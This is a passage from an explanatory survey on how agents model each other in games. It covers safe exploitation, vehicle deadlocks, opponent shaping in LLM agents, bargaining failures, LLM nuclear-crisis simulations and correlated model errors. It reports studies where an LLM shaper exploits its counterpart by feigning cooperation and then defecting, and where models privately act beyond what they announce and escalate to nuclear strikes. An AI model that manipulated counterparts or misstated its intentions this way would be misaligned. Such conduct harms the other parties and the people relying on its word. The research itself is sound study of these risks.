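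In some games, this kind of improvement is impossible. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) derives the limit for matching pennies. It defines an agent's loss as the gap between its payoff and what it could have earned by knowing the opponent's true policy. An agent that fully trusts its beliefs loses nothing if they are right and up to 2 if they are wrong. An agent that ignores them can lose up to 1 in either case. For every strategy in between, the maximum losses under right and wrong beliefs add up to at least 2, and a simple weighted mix of trusting and ignoring the beliefs achieves exactly 2.

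### Putting a limit on losses

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the safe value, which is the most the agent can guarantee itself. At each round, their agent picks the strategy that does best against its model among those that are ε-safe. It then updates ε:

new ε = old ε + f(t + 1) + (expected payoff against the opponent's actual move − safe value)

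The allowance grows when the model works and shrinks when it fails. The term f(t) is a small extra allowance that fades over time, such as 1/t in rock-paper-scissors. McCracken and Bowling proved that the agent's long-run average payoff is at least the safe value. In a finite match, its total expected loss can't exceed the sum of the extra allowances, which is about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds when f(t) is 1/t.

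In a test on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which tried to predict its opponents, 15 scored significantly higher with the method and none scored significantly lower. The weakest program, Peterbot, improved from −19,674 points to 101. The strongest barely changed, so the method prevents large losses without making a good model better. A program that always chose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability came 20th out of 25, which shows how much an agent can miss by taking no risk.

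Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly takes too much computation in larger games. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) gave a more practical method, which is to solve a modified game where the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it is the even mix if p is below about 0.56, rock one third of the time and paper two thirds if p is between 0.56 and 0.83, and always paper above that. Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response is the best strategy against the model among all those with the same or a smaller worst-case loss.

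The researchers tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player that always folds loses 750. The approximate best response to A60, a badly flawed program, won 2,170 from it. But A60 beat all six of the best responses computed for other programs, even though an ordinary near-equilibrium strategy won 93 from A60. The researchers then computed restricted Nash responses, choosing p so that each could lose only about 100 in the worst case. The one built for A60 won 582 from it, and the six built for other programs also beat A60.

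The restricted responses also performed better when an opponent changed slightly. Two of the programs came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to the first program won 75 against the second, while the best response to the second won 106 against it. With restricted responses, the corresponding figures were 105 and 111. An agent that expects its counterpart to be updated therefore has good reason to use a restricted response, even if its model of the current version is accurate.

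In newer work, the agent checks each strategy before using it. In Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), the agent treats a habit as exploitable only after a statistical test shows that it differs from equilibrium play. It then computes a restricted response and finds the most that any opponent could win against that response. If this exceeds a fixed budget, the agent tries a more cautious strategy. A wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its expected loss above the budget. In a small poker game called Leduc hold'em, a simple mixture of equilibrium play and a best response, based on the same evidence, could lose 2.04 chips per hand, 13.6 times the budget, while the new method stayed within it. However, the check requires a game small enough to search completely, and in a larger version of Leduc, short matches often provided too little evidence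 to confirm any weakness.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) presents a stricter rule, under which the agent risks only what its opponent has already given away. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains that the agent keeps a running total of "gifts", which are expected gains from the opponent's mistakes, not winnings from lucky cards. In one version, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy until the total covers the worst-case loss from a best response to its model of the opponent, and only then plays that best response. This guarantees at least the value of the game in expectation, even over a short match, whereas McCracken and Bowling's method can fall slightly short of it.

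But ordinary rock-paper-scissors contains no gifts. Every move averages 0 against the even mix, even when the opponent is predictable, so an agent following this rule never deviates from that mix. Suppose the game had a fourth move that lost to all the others. An opponent that played it once would give the agent a gift of 1, enough to cover the most the agent could lose by playing paper for one round. The rule is therefore useful only in games like poker, where some mistakes lose money even against an equilibrium player.

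### Why playing safe causes deadlock

A safe strategy also guarantees a minimum payoff in games where the players' interests partly overlap, but that minimum may be poor. In the narrow street, a vehicle avoids the worst result by waiting, so two cautious vehicles deadlock. The strategy with the best guaranteed average payoff is to go at random one time in eight, but two vehicles that use it still both wait in about 77% of meetings, and each gets only 0.5 on average.

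In rock-paper-scissors, if two cautious players both use the even mix, neither can do better by changing. On the street, however, if the other vehicle goes only one time in eight, going earns 2.25 on average and waiting earns 0.25. Each cautious vehicle should therefore go, but they will collide if both reason this way.

McCracken and Bowling acknowledge that the usual safe strategy assumes opponents with opposite goals and can lead an agent to accept much too little when that assumption is false. Researchers have since adapted the idea to other games. Damer and Gini's method for general two-player games accounts for the agent's confidence in its prediction, how a well-informed opponent would respond, and how much risk the agent will accept. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends restricted Nash responses to games with several players or partly shared interests. These methods can keep an agent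 from being too trusting or too cautious, but limiting losses doesn't by itself determine which of two similar vehicles should go first.

### Getting past a standoff

An agent can test its model with a small, reversible move, such as edging forward to see whether the other vehicle stays put. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), cars that planned with a model of the other driver inched forward at intersections or nudged into lanes to find out whether the driver would let them through, although they were not specifically programmed to do so. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) compared a probing car with one that learned only by watching. Probing led to better results overall in simulated driving, but the simulated human drivers never adapted to the car.

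The street example shows how reliable a probe must be to help. Suppose our agent again thinks the other vehicle is equally likely to be a yielder, which goes 10% of the time, or an asserter, which goes 90% of the time. Without a probe, the agent waits and averages 1. With a probe that always revealed the type, it would average 2.2, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1.2 to make one. A probe that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.56. One that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a response that suggests a yielder, the chance that the other vehicle will go is 0.26, just above the 0.25 threshold, and the agent still waits. A probe can also fail if the other vehicle is probing too, since each may treat the other's edging forward as a sign that it won't yield.

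Random delays don't require a model of the other vehicle. Suppose two stopped vehicles each pick a random delay of up to 10 seconds, and each needs one second to notice that the other has moved. There is a 19% chance that the second will set off before noticing the first. With delays of up to 30 seconds, that chance falls below 7%, but the average wait before the first vehicle moves rises from about 3 seconds to 10. Early Ethernet networks used a similar method, in which devices that had transmitted at the same time each waited a random time before trying again. Failed attempts matter much less in a network than on a road, so vehicles would also have to move slowly enough to stop if both set off. Randomness also helped in Mu and colleagues' A-or-B game, where two adaptive agents coordinated well only when they chose partly at random. Opinion-guided vehicles can build on small differences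 between them instead of relying on chance alone.

A time limit can turn a permanent deadlock into a delay if the fallback rule gives the vehicles different roles. If both reverse after 20 seconds and then drive forward again, they will meet in the same place. The rule could instead require the vehicle with the shorter distance to reverse to back up, which would work if both vehicles followed it and measured the distances the same way. Some of Chirra and colleagues' kitchen programs switched conventions when one failed, but the scores don't show how much this helped, so the evidence for fallback rules is weaker than the evidence for randomness. Li and Huang's poker agent has a simpler fallback, returning to equilibrium play when it no longer has evidence of a weakness. Unlike a fallback rule for two vehicles, this doesn't require the players to agree on anything.

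Agents can also avoid some standoffs by making their intentions easy to read. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) describes a distinction Anca Dragan and colleagues drew between predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects, and legible motion, which lets an observer infer the goal early. A robot arm reaching for the left of two cups moves predictably if it follows a nearly straight line, but more legibly if it first swings further left than necessary. A car that intends to wait can show this by stopping early and pulling well over to the side.

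Legible motion usually takes a little extra time or distance, but it can help others. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), a survey, cites experiments in which legible motion reduced the planning effort of people moving near a robot and made pedestrians feel safer. The observers in these studies were human, and another company's robotaxi may interpret an exaggerated movement differently, especially if its predictor was trained on few cars that move like that. Where interests conflict, a car could act as if it will go first just to get the other to yield.

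### Shaping what the other agent learns

A counterpart that learns will change its behaviour in response to an agent's actions. The agent can therefore choose actions for their effect on what the counterpart learns, as well as for their immediate payoff. Researchers call this opponent shaping. In *The Gift Exchange Game*, Damer, Gini and Rosenschein (2019) built a deliberately simple game for studying it, and used a search algorithm to find the best strategies for steering a learning opponent.

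LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, is an influential method from 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy settings θ₁ to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's settings θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change the opponent is about to make as it learns. That change depends partly on θ₁, so the agent can influence it. When two LOLA agents trained together in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat. But the method requires knowledge of how the opponent learns, and it looks only one learning step ahead. A later method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and finds out by trial and error how to influence it.

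*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. Two copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B played repeated games in which each picked one of two actions. One copy, the ordinary learner, saw the previous round and updated its policy after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of all earlier outcomes, and updated only after the ordinary learner had updated five times. The shaper's training therefore rewarded actions that raised its later payoffs by changing what the other agent learned. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

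| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, changed payoff | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its counterpart cooperating, then gradually defected more. In chicken, it soon stopped swerving, so the other agent learned to swerve. These results also held when the counterpart's initial level of cooperation was higher or lower. An ordinary learner that received extra information about past outcomes did not become an effective shaper, so the shaper's advantage didn't come from its memory alone.

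Shaping helped both agents in the stag hunt, where hunting a stag pays well only if both players do it, while hunting a hare gives a smaller but certain reward. Two ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, so playing safe again left both worse off. With a shaper, both agents consistently learned to hunt stags. In the changed prisoner's dilemma, which raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation, every run ended with both agents cooperating. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but this created an equilibrium in which the shaper cooperated while the other agent defected.

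The counterparts were easy to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it kept cooperating and earned 0.10. In matching pennies, it could have avoided its losses by choosing at random. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in two-action games without conversation, so a more capable agent may be harder to shape. It may also be better at shaping others, particularly if it can make promises or threats.

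### Whether to build agents that shape others

The best argument for building shapers is that learners on their own can get stuck with poor results, and a shaper can lead them to better ones without seeing their code or controlling their training. Any agent that deals repeatedly with a learner influences it, whether or not the agent's designer intended this. A designer who ignores that influence may build an agent that teaches the other to defect.

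The main argument against shaping is that nearly the same training produced both helpful and exploitative shapers, depending on the game and the shaper's payoffs. A higher total payoff doesn't show that shaping was harmless. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper raised the combined payoff from 2.00 to 4.06 per round but left its counterpart far worse off. A better test is whether the counterpart earns at least as much as it would without shaping. The stag-hunt shaper passes this test, but the chicken shaper doesn't. The study also never paired two shapers. If two fleets of vehicles each refused to yield in order to train the other to yield, they could cause the collisions that both are trying to avoid.

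Limiting an agent's losses offers some protection. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent using McCracken and Bowling's approach would go back to defecting once its losses from cooperating had used up its allowance. In the stag hunt, a small allowance would still let the agent try hunting stags. But this protection fails in chicken, because an agent that always swerves is already playing safe. The shaper's counterpart earned almost exactly what swerving guarantees, and it would have to risk a crash to earn more.

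## How wrong models of other agents cause harm

An agent can protect itself by limiting its losses, but a wrong model can also hurt the counterpart, the people the agents work for, and bystanders. The harm depends partly on the kind of error. An agent may trust its counterpart too much or too little. It may also wrongly assume that the counterpart is like itself or like a human, or that it will not change.

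### Five directions of error

An agent that trusts too much expects more restraint or honesty than it gets. In the narrow street, it goes when it should wait and may collide. In a negotiation, it believes a bluff and accepts a worse deal. Language-model agents also sometimes act on another agent's false claims without checking them.

The harm from too much suspicion is easier to overlook, because often nothing happens. Two cautious vehicles sit still, or a good deal falls through. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a bad one is worth $4,000 to the buyer. A buyer who thinks half the cars on sale are bad will pay at most $7,000, so the owner of a good car keeps it and they miss a joint gain of $2,000. Suspicion can also be self-fulfilling, because once the owners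 of good cars stop trying to sell, most of the cars on sale really are bad.

An agent that assumes its counterpart is like itself does well when the counterpart is a near-copy, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built on the same base model may reason about each other more easily. The assumption fails when the two agents follow different conventions, as the copies trained on American and Indian driving rules did.

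A robotaxi that expects other robotaxis to drive like people may misread why one has paused and join a standoff. Expecting AI agents to act like people can also make an agent too trusting. In 2024 studies that Hammond and colleagues cite, language models often responded more aggressively than people in military simulations, so a predictor fitted to how people act in crises would have expected too much restraint from them.

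A counterpart can change because its developer updates it or its user gives it new instructions. Its behaviour can also change while its policy stays the same, if the policy depends on something that hasn't come up yet, such as a deadline. Wrong assumptions about likeness or stability usually cause harm by making an agent too trusting or too suspicious, so a single encounter can involve several of the five errors.

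### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly overlapping interests reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. This includes failed contracts as well as wars. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, such as sellers working together to keep prices high.

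A wrong model can contribute to any of these failures, but they can also happen when the agents predict each other correctly.

| Failure | Example with a wrong model | Example with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Each vehicle expects the other to go, so both wait | Each knows the other chooses at random, and they still sometimes collide |
| Conflict | Both sides overrate their chance of winning and fight | Both players in a prisoner's dilemma expect defection and defect |
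| Collusion | Sellers that ignore their rivals' prices both charge too much | Each seller correctly expects a price cut to provoke another, so neither cuts |

Some harms fit none of the three. If a buyer believes a seller's bluff and pays $90 for something it could have bought for $60, the buyer's user loses $30. The deal is still efficient, because no other price would help the buyer without hurting the seller.

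Errors in the same direction can have different effects. Too much suspicion can lead two vehicles with a shared goal to block a street, or start a fight between two states with different goals. Among sellers it might help customers, because a seller that expects its rival to undercut it has a reason to cut its own price first.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may also be better at pursuing selfish aims.

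### When both sides expect to win

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight when both would do better by agreeing to the likely result and avoiding the losses. Suppose two sides dispute 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. If both correctly believe they would win half the time, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is at least as good for both as fighting.

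Suppose two agents can split 100 units or fight over them. The winner of a fight gets all 100, but each agent uses up 10 units in fighting. If each thinks it would win 70% of the time, each expects a net gain of 60 from fighting and demands at least that much in a split. No split gives both agents 60, so they fight. At least one of them must be wrong, because their chances of winning can't add up to 140%. If each really wins half the time, each gains 40 on average, and the fight destroys 20 units that they could have shared.

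The sides can still agree if they are only slightly overconfident. Writing p₁ and p₂ for each side's belief that it will win, an acceptable split exists if

(100p₁ − 10) + (100p₂ − 10) ≤ 100

which means that p₁ + p₂ must be no more than 1.2. If both believe they would win 60% of the time, an equal split just satisfies them. A more destructive fight leaves more room for error. If it cost each side 25, two sides that each expected to win 70% of the time would demand only 45 and could still agree.

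Comparing estimates first may not solve the problem, because each side has a motive to overstate its strength. If one side persuades the other that it would win 70% of the time, the other expects only 20 units from fighting. The first side can then hold out for up to 80 units, instead of 60. A weak side gains from making the same claim, so the listener has reason to doubt it even when it is true. A strong side may also keep its best evidence secret, because revealing a new weapon could help the enemy prepare for it.

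Fights can happen even when an agent's beliefs are calibrated. Suppose our agent can make one final offer on how to split 100 units. It knows there is a 60% chance that its counterpart is weak, meaning it would win 30% of fights, and a 40% chance that it is strong and would win half. A weak counterpart accepts 20 units, but a strong one needs 40. Offering 40 always succeeds and leaves our agent with 60. Offering 20 leaves our agent with 80 if the counterpart is weak, but leads to a fight worth 40 to our agent if the counterpart is strong, for an average of 64. Our agent therefore offers 20 and fights 40% of the time.

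Our agent could avoid these fights if it knew which kind of counterpart it faced, but a weak counterpart gains by hiding its weakness. Hammond and colleagues conclude that such problems arise from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general advances in AI may not solve them by default.

### Nuclear crises between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how language models judge each other in a simulated crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a full nuclear attack. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

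At each turn, a model first judged whether its opponent's actions matched its announcements and whether it carried out its threats. It then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced.

| Model | Acted as announced | Opponents' ratings that were "highly credible" | Average error of its forecasts | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
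|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 51% | 85 points | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 52% | 97 points | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 149 points | 8% |

The credibility ratings roughly matched behaviour, since opponents trusted Gemini least and it kept its word least often. The forecasts are harder to assess because the scale is uneven. All the conventional military options lie between 40 and 100, and Payne counts a forecast as accurate if it is within 50 points, so a forecast of large exercises (40) would count as accurate even if the opponent launched a full-scale assault (80).

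These averages also don't show how Claude's behavior differed by level of action. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions, but went further than announced in 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. Opponents missed this pattern and didn't adapt, although they could see a record of the last five turns. GPT-5.2 attributed the gap to Claude's "poor self-calibration". Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and didn't consider that Claude might be exceeding its announcements on purpose. That reading assumes Claude's written reasoning fairly explains why it acted.

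The most damaging errors came from expecting GPT-5.2 to stay restrained. Without a deadline, it usually held back and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, its average action rose from 78 to 200 points and it won six of eight games. In one of them, after GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes. In another, Claude was close to victory one turn before the deadline and expected a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won.

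A better forecaster would have asked what GPT-5.2 stood to lose if it kept holding back as the deadline approached. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

All three models escalated often. In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. This may slightly overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the options above that level are threats. Three games ended in full nuclear war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which included threats and demonstrations. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing.

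### Why the games are poor forecasts

Payne's rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and territory decided the winner. In one scenario, both sides were also told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

The game also included random accidents, which could only make an action more extreme, according to *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They happened 46 times, affecting about 7% of all actions, and caused two of the three full nuclear wars. In one of those two wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final warning. If Payne scored forecasts against what happened after an accident, the accidents would also have made some forecasts look worse.

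The 95% figure can also be misleading about how the models usually behaved. According to the post, even the most aggressive model chose an option at or above the tactical nuclear level in at most 11% of its actions. An average game had about 31 actions, so if each had an independent 10% chance of reaching that level, about 96% of games would include at least one such action.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes the closest thing to a replication. Its AI players led two nuclear states in a border crisis, but could set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The states avoided war, and avoided it again after one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war followed only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. This instruction may have ruled out the compromises that Fearon's argument depends on.

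League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives caused the escalation. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and how players chose moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) instead attributes the escalation to training data that contains much more reasoning about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation.

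More realistic scenarios have produced less extreme results. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that games like Payne's offer limited insight into real crises. Keay simulated detailed scenarios hundreds of times, such as a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most conflicts ended in stalemates, pauses or coercive bargaining. First use tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional war, which resembles GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline.

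A much larger test suggests that a language model's choices in a crisis are hard to predict even from its own earlier answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. When a model was asked the same question five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of escalation prompts, so an observer who treated one answer as the model's settled policy would often be wrong. The models faced no opponent, so the test doesn't measure how well they predict each other.

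These objections cast more doubt on Payne's escalation rates than on the findings about prediction. The forecasters played under the same rules as their opponents, and they still mistook earlier restraint for a lasting trait. But the size of that effect is uncertain because there were only 21 games.

### When many agents make the same mistake

Agents built on the same base model share its training, so they are likely to misjudge the same counterparts. Suppose each of 100 robotaxis has a 10% chance each day of misreading a new type of vehicle and getting stuck. If their errors are independent, about ten get stuck each day. If they all make the same error together, all 100 get stuck on about one day in ten, and none do on the other days. The average is the same, but 100 robotaxis blocking streets on the same day could stop traffic across a city.

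Asking other copies for a second opinion gives little protection. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model, and 0.40 between those of different models. If the errors of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten agents on the same model are therefore worth about 1.4, and ten with the correlation found between different models are worth about 2.2. In a simulated prediction market, ten honest agents on the same model answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone.

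*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests that overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures may be responsible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also links similar errors to a shared developer, base architecture and model size.

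But part of the correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* comes from how it measures errors. It subtracts what happened (1 or 0) from each forecast, so an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every model's error in the same direction. Two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on which baseline, models and questions researchers choose.

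Using several base models probably helps, but less than one would expect from the number of models. Individual companies may have little reason to do it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off because its failures are correlated. These studies did not measure how well agents predict each other, so they are only indirect evidence that agents share errors about their counterparts.

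### Harms outside the laboratory

Some of these harms have already happened, but it is often unclear how much wrong models contributed. Robotaxi standoffs have blocked streets. German petrol stations raised their margins after adopting pricing software. In markets with two stations, the increase was 28%, according to an early version of the study that Hammond and colleagues cite. The link to wrong models is clearest for the book about flies that was priced at $23 million, but that mistake did little harm.

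The evidence on failures in joint coding falls between observation and simulation, because the agents edited real programs but in tests that researchers designed.

The evidence that wrong models of an adversary could make a war more likely comes from simulations and from arguments like Fearon's. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). But language models already advise military strategists, so a language model's wrong forecast of an adversary could influence a human decision. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes calls to restrict such uses as premature and instead proposes practical measures to manage escalation. To test those measures against the errors in Payne's games, researchers would need to check whether a language model detects when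 an adversary's incentives are about to change, as well as whether it recommends restraint.
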